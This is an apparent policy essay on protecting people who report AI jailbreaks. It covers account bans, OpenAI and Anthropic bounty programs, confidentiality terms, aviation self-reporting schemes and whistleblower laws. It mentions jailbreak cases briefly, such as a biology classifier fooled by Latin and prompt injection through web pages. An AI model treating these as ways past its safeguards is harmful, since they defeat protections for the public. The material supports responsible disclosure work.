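HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbor, called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, in 2022 and describes it as widely adopted. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (pwnkit, 2026) found it in 171 (29 percent) of the 590 programs that a researcher's account could see in May 2026. This figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from the maker of an automated testing tool, and the page is dated May 6 but describes an event on May 11. Other programs may have written their own safe harbors.

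When The New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research, which involved prompting its model, amounted to hacking. OpenAI would gain very little by suing a hobbyist for similar research, but it can close the hobbyist's account without going to court.

### Suspended researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal by 23 researchers, contains the most direct evidence that AI companies have suspended people who were testing their systems. To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all done so, Midjourney most often. The researchers withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't tell how many suspensions there were or what caused each one.

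They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23. He found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Losing paid accounts without refunds quickly costs hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney made it difficult to open new ones by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

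The paper also summarizes informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. Some people waited to see what happened to whoever tested a system first, then copied that person's methods. Some chose milder attacks than they might have, or showed their findings only to close contacts. Many tested Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account that anyone could close.

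These conversations are weak evidence of how common the fear is. They left out people who were too worried to do the research at all, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But people who write a paper calling for protection are more likely than most to have had a bad experience. The researchers note that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accuse AI companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) goes further and claims that companies often block research by "suspending researchers who report flaws". Suspending researchers because of their reports would be retaliation, but the paper supports only the narrower claim that companies suspended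 people during their research. A filter that reacted to the test prompts could explain most of those cases.

### A promise about the account

The paper proposes that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It also waives the parts of its terms that forbid the research, and if someone else sues the researcher, it makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, the company promises to "make all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the researcher's account.

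Both commitments would cover attempts to make a model do things its usage policy prohibits. In return, researchers would report their findings promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for the agreed period. They would also have to avoid harming other users, and stop testing if they came across someone else's private data.

The technical safe harbor matters more for AI than for most software. A security researcher can often test a program on their own computer, but the leading AI models run on AI companies' machines, and nobody can test them without access. A researcher who loses an account may lose the tool they use for the rest of their work. Suspensions can also discourage honest testers more than attackers with throwaway accounts.

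The freelance programmer in the earlier example could accept a much higher risk of a ban when almost certain of reinstatement. "All reasonable efforts" might not make anyone that certain, but the paper also calls for a transparent appeals process and for the company to reinstate people it has penalized for good-faith research.

### How to keep abusers out

A criminal could claim to be a researcher too. The paper offers companies two ways to deal with this, and they suit different people.

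A company could let universities, government bodies or nonprofits vet researchers and decide who may test its models. Each organization would answer for any misuse and use its own API keys, so the company could trace every request to the organization responsible. Meta already gives researchers access to social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way.

Having outside organizations vouch for researchers makes it hard for a stranger to qualify for a safe harbor by claiming good intentions, and it keeps the company from picking only researchers it likes. But the company still picks the organizations, and it could leave out its harshest critics. A hobbyist with no employer or university might not find anyone willing to vouch for them.

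The other way is to suspend accounts as usual and let an independent reviewer reinstate people whose conduct met the rules. This works for people who never planned to do research. The reviewer could apply the conditions suggested earlier for good-faith reports. Someone who collected dangerous answers for a month and mentioned the jailbreak only after the company caught them would not qualify.

The paper argues that a safe harbor judged after the fact wouldn't help malicious users more than having no safe harbor. This is convincing for most subjects but less so for biological weapons, where somebody could get the answer they wanted, report the jailbreak the same evening and ask for protection. A ban wouldn't take back the answer, but the promise of protection might have made the attempt look less risky. A company could reasonably restrict tests on such subjects to people it has already checked,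 while still protecting people who find a failure by accident and stop at the first dangerous answer.

Companies also have to build research exemptions into their automated filters. Otherwise, the enforcement system may suspend a researcher's account over a test that the disclosure program's staff approved. Separate, labeled test accounts solve this for planned research, but they don't help people who come across a jailbreak by accident in their everyday accounts.

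In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for standard report forms and rules for researchers, and for disclosure programs that cover a broad range of AI flaws and include legal safe harbors. They also called for a way to pass reports to every company a flaw affects, because a single jailbreak can work on several companies' models.

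### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized and agrees not to take legal action over it. The company also grants "limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service" and supports researchers if a third party pursues them over authorized work. The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

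The exemptions could indirectly protect a researcher's account, because a company that has waived its rule against jailbreaks for a particular test has no violation to punish. But HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention suspensions or bans, and a limited exemption may not cover everything a researcher does.

In its guide for companies, HackerOne recommends that a safe harbor apply by default, including to research that someone did before sending a report. The company shouldn't decide alone whether the researcher acted in good faith, and it shouldn't withdraw the protection later because of a disagreement. This advice would suit the hobbyist well. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* and Klyman and colleagues' memo among the recommendations that its AI safe harbor follows.

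The AI safe harbor has two large gaps. New programs get the older safe harbor automatically, but companies have to turn on the AI version. Adopting it also doesn't change which flaws a company's program accepts, so a company could adopt it and still exclude jailbreaks.

In its announcement, HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI safe harbor. In the record of Anthropic's security program from May 7, 2026, the fields for both of HackerOne's safe harbors are blank. A company that has adopted one displays a badge on its program page, so a researcher can check before testing.

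According to pwnkit, HackerOne can also penalize people who misuse AI to write reports, with a final warning, then a 12-month suspension, then a permanent ban. Misuse includes made-up technical details, missing proof and reports on subjects the program doesn't accept. The problem is real, since a flood of worthless AI-written reports led the software project curl to end its bounty program. But a hobbyist who asks a chatbot to write up a jailbreak and sends it to the wrong program could put a second account at risk.

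### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was starting to test one, by invitation only. By the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had several such programs.

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public. It pays for reports of AI-specific problems, such as text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data. It also accepts reports about ways to evade OpenAI's suspensions and bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. The announcement doesn't include a promise not to take action against a reporter's account.

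In 2024, after seeing an early draft of the researchers' proposal, OpenAI expanded its legal safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The researchers found it somewhat unclear which activities this covered, so a hobbyist who isn't an academic would have to guess whether their testing qualified.

For biology, both companies run private programs to find universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a wide range of dangerous questions. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI made its program permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience. Those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI doesn't explain in its invitation what happens to a tester's ChatGPT account if the testing triggers a filter.

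Anthropic pays participants in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* up to $35,000. They create a separate account with an email address from HackerOne and get free access to a version of the model for "authorized red-teaming activities". Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids bypassing safeguards without prior permission, so participants who stay within the program's limits aren't breaking that rule. But the permission is for the test model, and the program page doesn't mention participants' personal accounts.

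Anthropic also has an ordinary security bounty, for flaws in its code and infrastructure. As of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. It keeps the discretion that the 2024 paper criticized, and the promise doesn't cover account bans. Jailbreaks are excluded from this program too, and Anthropic asks people to email them to a separate address. People who do so can't rely on the promise about legal action, since it applies to research that follows the security program's policy.

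### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic opened its most accessible jailbreak program after an outside report led to every customer losing access to its newest public model, Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

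The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' method for getting Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specifics about the government's concern. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks the method.

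Alongside the relaunch, Anthropic announced a program on HackerOne where researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Submitters may also report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

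Anthropic published a draft scale for judging how serious such jailbreaks are, from 0 to 4. Reviewers consider:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack; and
- how easily an attacker could find it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing gets a 0 overall. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0 for how easily an attacker could find it, while one that is already public gets the full score. By Anthropic's measure, a private report can make a jailbreak less dangerous than a public post would, so the company has a good reason to protect people who report privately.

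Anthropic did not promise to protect reporters' accounts in either of its two announcements of the cyber program. A researcher could argue that a public request for jailbreaks gives permission to look for them, and Anthropic could answer that it asked for reports but never waived its rules. The company could prevent this dispute by adding a sentence to the program's terms that protects reporters' accounts, and it could limit that protection to people who stop once they have shown that the safeguard fails.

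The table summarizes what the companies' published descriptions offer.

| Program | Which jailbreaks it accepts | Confidentiality agreement | Protection for accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | None | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Required | None mentioned, though applicants need an existing ChatGPT account |
| Anthropic security bounty | None | None, but researchers wait for written confirmation before publishing | None mentioned; testers create separate accounts |
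| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Required | Permission to test on a separate account; nothing about personal accounts |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Not required | None mentioned |

None of these descriptions includes a promise not to ban an ordinary personal account. The companies may well be lenient with people who report through these programs, but a user can't know that before reporting.

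### The fight over confidentiality

Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for AI companies before release. They complain that many companies have no official way to report a jailbreak. Where a reporting program exists, participants usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company grades their findings by rules it often doesn't publish.

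Anthropic's biology agreement forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the program without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be unable to warn the other companies. They propose that participants be allowed to inform governments and other affected companies, and to publish a general account of their work after a fix or a reasonable delay.

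A working biology jailbreak could help someone build a weapon if it became public before the company fixed it, and even the test questions could be useful to that person. This is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher may never say that a flaw existed and that the company has fixed it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure, more than the level of risk, explains why Anthropic is much more open about cybersecurity than about biology. The timing of the cyber program supports this. But knowledge of a software flaw can also help defenders, while instructions for making a pathogen help far fewer of them. Anthropic could therefore have chosen the same rules without government pressure.

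Some people would rather not take part on these terms. One user on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that OpenAI's program was within their interests, but "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". The NDA, rather than fear of a ban, put this user off, so a promise to protect accounts wouldn't have changed their mind, though a narrower agreement might have.

Google rejects a disclosure program for jailbreaks. It accepts some reports about attacks on its AI systems through its vulnerability program, but directs complaints about harmful content to its in-product feedback tools. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its reason, that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

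The Fable 5 case supports both sides. Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report in less than three weeks, so a single report can lead to a quick fix. But the fix also caused more false positives, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Google is right that closing one loophole doesn't solve the larger problem, but that is a poor reason to refuse a detailed report about it.

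When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, they could flag a particular answer but found no way to describe a method. The thumbs-down button gave them no confirmation that Google had received anything. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) asks people to report safety problems with its models by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

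Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports for fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help a victim prove negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence, which could also result from an overworked safety team.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that people outside the bounty programs have nowhere to safely disclose a biology jailbreak to the companies. But Anthropic has published email addresses for jailbreak reports, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form let anyone submit a universal biology jailbreak. The criticism holds up better on the sender's safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that testing a model for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies and that existing safe harbors may not cover such testing.

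The four changes they ask companies to make right away are narrower confidentiality agreements, published grading rules, year-round programs and more sharing of jailbreaks among companies. A promise to protect accounts isn't among them. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected company and pay rewards. These changes would do a lot for professionals who already intend to report, but a hobbyist with one personal account would still need to know whether the company will close it.

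### FLARE-AI and evidence that is illegal to keep

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, addresses some of the practical obstacles. They surveyed existing reporting systems, few of which accepted anonymous reports, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the experts tried the form with real flaws they had found earlier.

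The existing forms varied widely in how much information they required. OpenAI's bug bounty form had seven fields, and one run by the research organization MITRE had 53. A short form is easier to complete, but the company may not learn which version of a model failed or whether the user reached it through an app or the API. FLARE-AI starts with a few questions and then shows only the follow-up questions that apply. The user can send the finished report to several companies and coordinators at once, or download it and decide later.

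The tool can make reporting quicker, and it accepts anonymous reports. But it can't stop a company from banning someone whose report identifies them, because only the company can promise not to.

Even a safe harbor would not be enough for users who report that an image generator produced child sexual abuse material, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime, whatever their reason for having it. A user who saves the image and attaches it to a report, as they would with any other flaw, may be committing a second offense by sending it. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems they surveyed, the AI Incident Database, gave people guidance about such material. They added guidance to FLARE-AI after child safety experts warned that a reporting form could spread the material.

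A company's safe harbor can't remove the risk of prosecution, because a company can give up only its own right to sue. The 2024 proposal therefore asked governments for clear guidelines on testing models for illegal content and, where appropriate, for safe harbors of their own. It noted that guaranteeing these might require legislation.

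## Immunity and legal protection for people who report

American pilots who accidentally break a flying rule can report it to NASA and usually avoid a fine or suspension. This is the closest precedent for protecting a hobbyist who reports a jailbreak, because it covers people who report their own violations. Whistleblower laws mainly protect employees who report their employers, and they give AI users almost no protection.

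### How pilots report their own violations

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

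The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and punishes them for violations, started a reporting program in 1975. It asked NASA, which can't suspend licenses, to receive the reports because the FAA recognized that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and handles a report in four steps.

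1. The pilot describes what happened and puts their name and contact details on a separate identification strip.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. An analyst may phone the pilot with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report, and NASA destroys the original.

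The FAA may not use these reports, or anything derived from them, as evidence against a pilot. But it can learn of the same violation in another way, such as from a controller who saw the plane stray from its assigned altitude. In that case the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets the conditions in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

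- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacks the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who avoids a suspension this way still has a violation on record, so they can't use the waiver again for five years. But they can keep sending reports, and the FAA still can't use those as evidence. The waiver covers fines and suspensions but not the revocation of a license, which is the closest thing in aviation to a permanent ban.

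NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to crash investigators and the FAA, without removing the names. The waiver also protects only the person named on the report's identification strip. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes pilots who filed one report for themselves and their first officer, which left the first officer without immunity.

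According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it. NASA received about 400 reports a month early on and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. It has received over 2.3 million in total. This growth doesn't show how much the immunity matters, because the FAA offered a waiver from the start. People also fly much more than they did in 1976, and airlines can now forward copies of reports from their own systems.

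The reports lead to repairs. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to airports, manufacturers and other organizations that can fix a hazard. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, after which the airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X. Another alert led the FAA to correct a discrepancy between two navigation charts. NASA calls the number of crashes such changes have prevented "unknowable". Flying has become safer since the 1970s for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training.

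### Denmark's reform

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to disclose the contents of safety reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the authority, states that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Air traffic controllers could also face penalties for incidents that were partly their own fault, which gave them another reason not to report. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained the problem on prime-time television, and the following year parliament unanimously changed the law.

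Under the new system, which took effect in August 2001, aviation staff had to report certain incidents, the authorities had to keep the reports confidential, and nobody could prosecute or discipline people on the basis of what they had reported. People qualify for immunity only if they report within 72 hours, and immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An official who reveals a reporter's identity without permission commits an offense.

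Reporters who have immunity can still face changes to their work. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that an employer may retrain a controller or limit the positions they work in, as long as the purpose is to restore their competence and not to punish them.

The best-known figures come from Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider. GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, reports that Naviair received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from 15 the year before. Much of the increase came from kinds of incidents that controllers hadn't previously reported at all. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come too close together, about tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

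The government's own figures are less dramatic. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records 3,617 reports from the whole aviation sector in 2002, of which about 24 percent (roughly 870) came from air traffic. Pilots could already report operational incidents in flight under the old system, and these reports rose by more than 75 percent.

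Even those increases can't measure the effect of immunity, because Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time. The fall after 1997 is better evidence that fear mattered, since the main change was that outsiders could read the reports. Reports also fell in the Netherlands after prosecutors took three Amsterdam controllers to court over a 1998 incident, in which a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its takeoff because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The number of incident reports dropped by half, Moxon writes for FlightGlobal, an aviation news site. The court found the controllers partly to blame but didn't punish them, so the prosecution alone was apparently enough to frighten their colleagues. An AI company that bans someone for a week and then apologizes could frighten other users in the same way.

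According to Dekker and Laursen, reports generally increase greatly when a system becomes confidential, and fall or stop when a court case threatens to expose the people who sent them. Most of this evidence comes from people who support such systems, and none comes from a controlled experiment. It is still more direct than the surveys of employees' fears, because it counts reports.

### Why more reports need not mean more errors

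Reports from Danish controllers rose from 15 to 980, probably because controllers started to mention incidents they used to keep to themselves rather than because they had become more careless. Paul Wilson, an official at the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, estimated that controllers probably failed to report more than 10 incidents for every one they did, according to FlightGlobal. If he was right, reports could increase tenfold with no increase in incidents.

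A fall in reports doesn't prove that safety has improved, just as a fall in complaints about an AI filter doesn't prove that the filter has improved. NASA received 39 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights.

Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, encountered this problem in a study of hospitals published in 1996. She expected nursing units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors. Medical investigators looked for errors in eight units at two hospitals over six months by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Of the 289 staff surveyed about their managers and colleagues, 159 responded.

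The units with better leadership had more detected errors. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their correlation with ratings of how well the nurse manager coached staff was 0.74 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the study, gives Edmondson's explanation that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their mistakes. In a more punitive unit, a nurse said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001).

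The strongest support for her explanation comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators found them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for those that also appeared in the charts. If units with good managers had actually made more mistakes, the correlation should have been just as strong for the errors in the charts.

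But eight units is a very small sample. A direct measure of willingness to report correlated less strongly with error rates, at 0.55, and that correlation was not significant by the study's threshold. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected.

An AI company can distinguish a greater willingness to report from a rise in failures better than a hospital can. It could test its safeguards every month with the same set of several thousand jailbreaks and harmless questions, much as Edmondson's investigators read patient charts. If reports tripled after the company promised immunity while the test results stayed the same, users had probably become more willing to report. If the test results also got worse, the safeguards had deteriorated. Without such a check, a manager whose bonus depends on low complaint numbers has a reason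 to oppose immunity.

Denmark's runway figures follow the pattern a working reporting system should produce, with more reports followed by fewer incidents. The reports revealed many cases in which private pilots had entered a runway without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority ran a campaign about the problem in the autumn of 2002. Recorded cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year, slightly more than in 2002, so a general drop in reporting is unlikely to explain the fall.

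### Whistleblower laws for AI companies' employees

Employees of AI companies can lose far more than an account. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law had offered him little protection.

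The threatened loss was an irreversible penalty for speaking, since the promise had no end date. OpenAI withdrew the threat only because someone was willing to risk the money and journalists took an interest. A colleague who signed and said nothing would not have made the news, so nobody knows how many warnings the agreements prevented.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers these employees feared weren't illegal. Newer laws and bills are meant to protect people who report such dangers too.

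| | Who it covers | What they can report | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Employees of developers of the most advanced models; contractors are left out | Any employee: violations of the law, including SB 53. Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents: also catastrophic risks | A lawsuit for damages, a court order and attorney's fees; state fines of up to $10,000 |
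| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019) | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Compensation and other remedies under national law |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, serious dangers that a company fails to address, and security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |

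Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, warns that this requirement could itself discourage reporting. An employee who expects 49 deaths isn't clearly protected, and nobody can estimate the toll of a new kind of accident that precisely.

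SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who used it monthly updates and brief the board every quarter. It also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from taking these concerns to the authorities, as the text on FindLaw shows. The ban would have only partly helped Kokotajlo, because he wanted to warn the public, and the law protects disclosures to officials and certain people inside the company.

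The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. They can use an online tool to report anonymously to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. LawAI points out that the directive, unlike SB 53, also protects whistleblowers' family members. This could matter in the San Francisco area, where spouses often both work in AI.

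The American bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, has the broadest test of the three. It covers a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Nobody could sign these rights away in a contract. Employees would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if it hadn't decided within 180 days.

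Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, showed no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave the protections a better chance of a vote. In August, Sayidali and her co-authors were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals. A separate bill from October would protect employees who report violations of consumer protection and antitrust law to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026).

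Retaliation is hard to prove even when a law prohibits it. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof in such disputes. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to the penalty, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. No such rule covers users who suspect they were really banned for a safety report.

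### What the law gives ordinary users

Suppose four people discover that a biology classifier ignores dangerous questions written in Latin, and each wants to warn the authorities. California law probably protects a member of the company's safety team. It protects a colleague in marketing only if they reasonably believe that the company broke a law. SB 53 doesn't protect a contractor who tests the model, but the federal bill would. Neither protects a customer.

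The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. A hobbyist with a subscription pays the company, so the company is not their employer under the bill. A researcher who earns bug bounties might argue that they count as a contractor, but the bill protects only "any lawful act". It also forbids retaliation only in the terms of someone's work, which doesn't cover a ban on their personal ChatGPT account.

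SB 53 requires the state to set up a way for the public, as well as developers, to report critical safety incidents, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading, SB 53* (2025). But most of the incidents defined in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after a company loses control of a model, so a jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone wouldn't normally qualify. A user who reported an incident would have no protection under the law's retaliation rules if the company then closed their account.

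The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 sounds more promising because it protects customers. It voids terms in standard contracts that forbid or penalize reviews of a product or service. Congress passed it after businesses had used small print to threaten customers over bad reviews. The FTC and the states enforce it.

An AI company therefore couldn't write into its consumer terms that anyone who publicly calls its filters useless will lose their account. A post that says "this chatbot told me how to poison someone" is also an assessment of the service, so the Act should protect the user's right to publish it. But the Act doesn't excuse how the user obtained the answer, so if they used a jailbreak, the company can ban them for that without acting against the review.

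The outcome is less clear if the company bans an honest reviewer under a general term that lets it close accounts at its discretion. The Act targets contract terms that restrict or penalize reviews, and the company could argue that this term does neither. The user would also need evidence of the company's motive. The Act offers very little to someone who wants to report privately and keep their account.

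### An aviation-style rule for AI accounts

AI companies could use contracts to give users who report the protection that the law doesn't. The rule below combines the FAA's rule with the conditions suggested earlier for good-faith reports. The proposal is original and untested.

1. The hobbyist reports the jailbreak within 10 days to an independent body, which AI companies pay for but don't control.
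2. The body issues a dated receipt that briefly describes the failure. Its staff ask any questions they have, then delete the hobbyist's name and contact details.
3. Staff reproduce the failure on a test account and send the company their own version of it. The hobbyist's exact prompt would be almost as good as a name, since the company could search its logs for it.
4. The company has to answer by a deadline, either with a fix or with its reasons for not making one. The body publishes a summary without the dangerous details.
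5. If the company later finds the hobbyist's original chat on its own and wants to penalize the account, the hobbyist can show the receipt. The company may record the violation but may not suspend or ban the account for it.

The fourth step makes up for a weakness in the American system. NASA can't make an airport repaint a taxiway, so it depends on people who can. That works reasonably well among airports and regulators. A jailbreak report could more easily sit unanswered in an AI company's inbox, and users who never hear back tend to stop reporting.

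| | FAA rule for pilots | Rule for AI accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Inadvertent violations | Accidental failures, and brief tests that stop once the safeguard has failed |
| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents, lack of competence | Crimes, using or sharing a dangerous answer, deliberate tests on weapons of mass killing |
| Deadline | 10 days | 10 days, and before the company contacts the user about it |
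| Repeat use | No violation found in the past five years | One waiver every 12 months, with no limit on reports |
| Penalties waived | Fines and suspensions | Suspensions and bans, including permanent ones |
| What remains | A finding of violation | A record of the violation, a block on the prompt and possibly a short training course |

The biggest change is in the first row. If a company copied the FAA's rule word for word, the rule would protect a novelist whose poisoning scene happened to get past a filter, but not the hobbyist, because it covers only inadvertent violations and a jailbreak attempt is deliberate. A pilot who deliberately flew at the wrong altitude to see whether controllers would notice would also get no waiver. That is right because the pilot's test could kill people, whereas testing a chatbot's filter on a harmless topic endangers nobody.

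New Zealand's aviation authority has a better test for deciding whether to use a safety report against someone. According to GAIN Working Group E, it asks whether the person was reckless, and it forgives carelessness. By that standard, a user who asks a jailbroken model how to pick a lock and then stops has not been reckless, but one who asks for a complete nerve gas recipe has been, even if they intended to report the answer.

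Aviation's exclusion for accidents doesn't carry over well to AI companies. Aviation can leave accidents out because separate investigators look into every crash. Nobody routinely investigates when a chatbot's answer contributes to an injury, so a company that excluded all cases of harm would lose the most important reports. A parent whose child followed dangerous advice should be able to report it without risking the family's account. The exclusion should apply only to people who meant to cause the harm.

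### How a waiver changes the decision to report

The waiver can make reporting safer than silence. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that the company will discover the freelance programmer's jailbreak on its own and permanently ban the account, which would cost the programmer $20,000. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $100. If a report would get that ban waived nine times out of ten, the report is worth $90 to the programmer as insurance.

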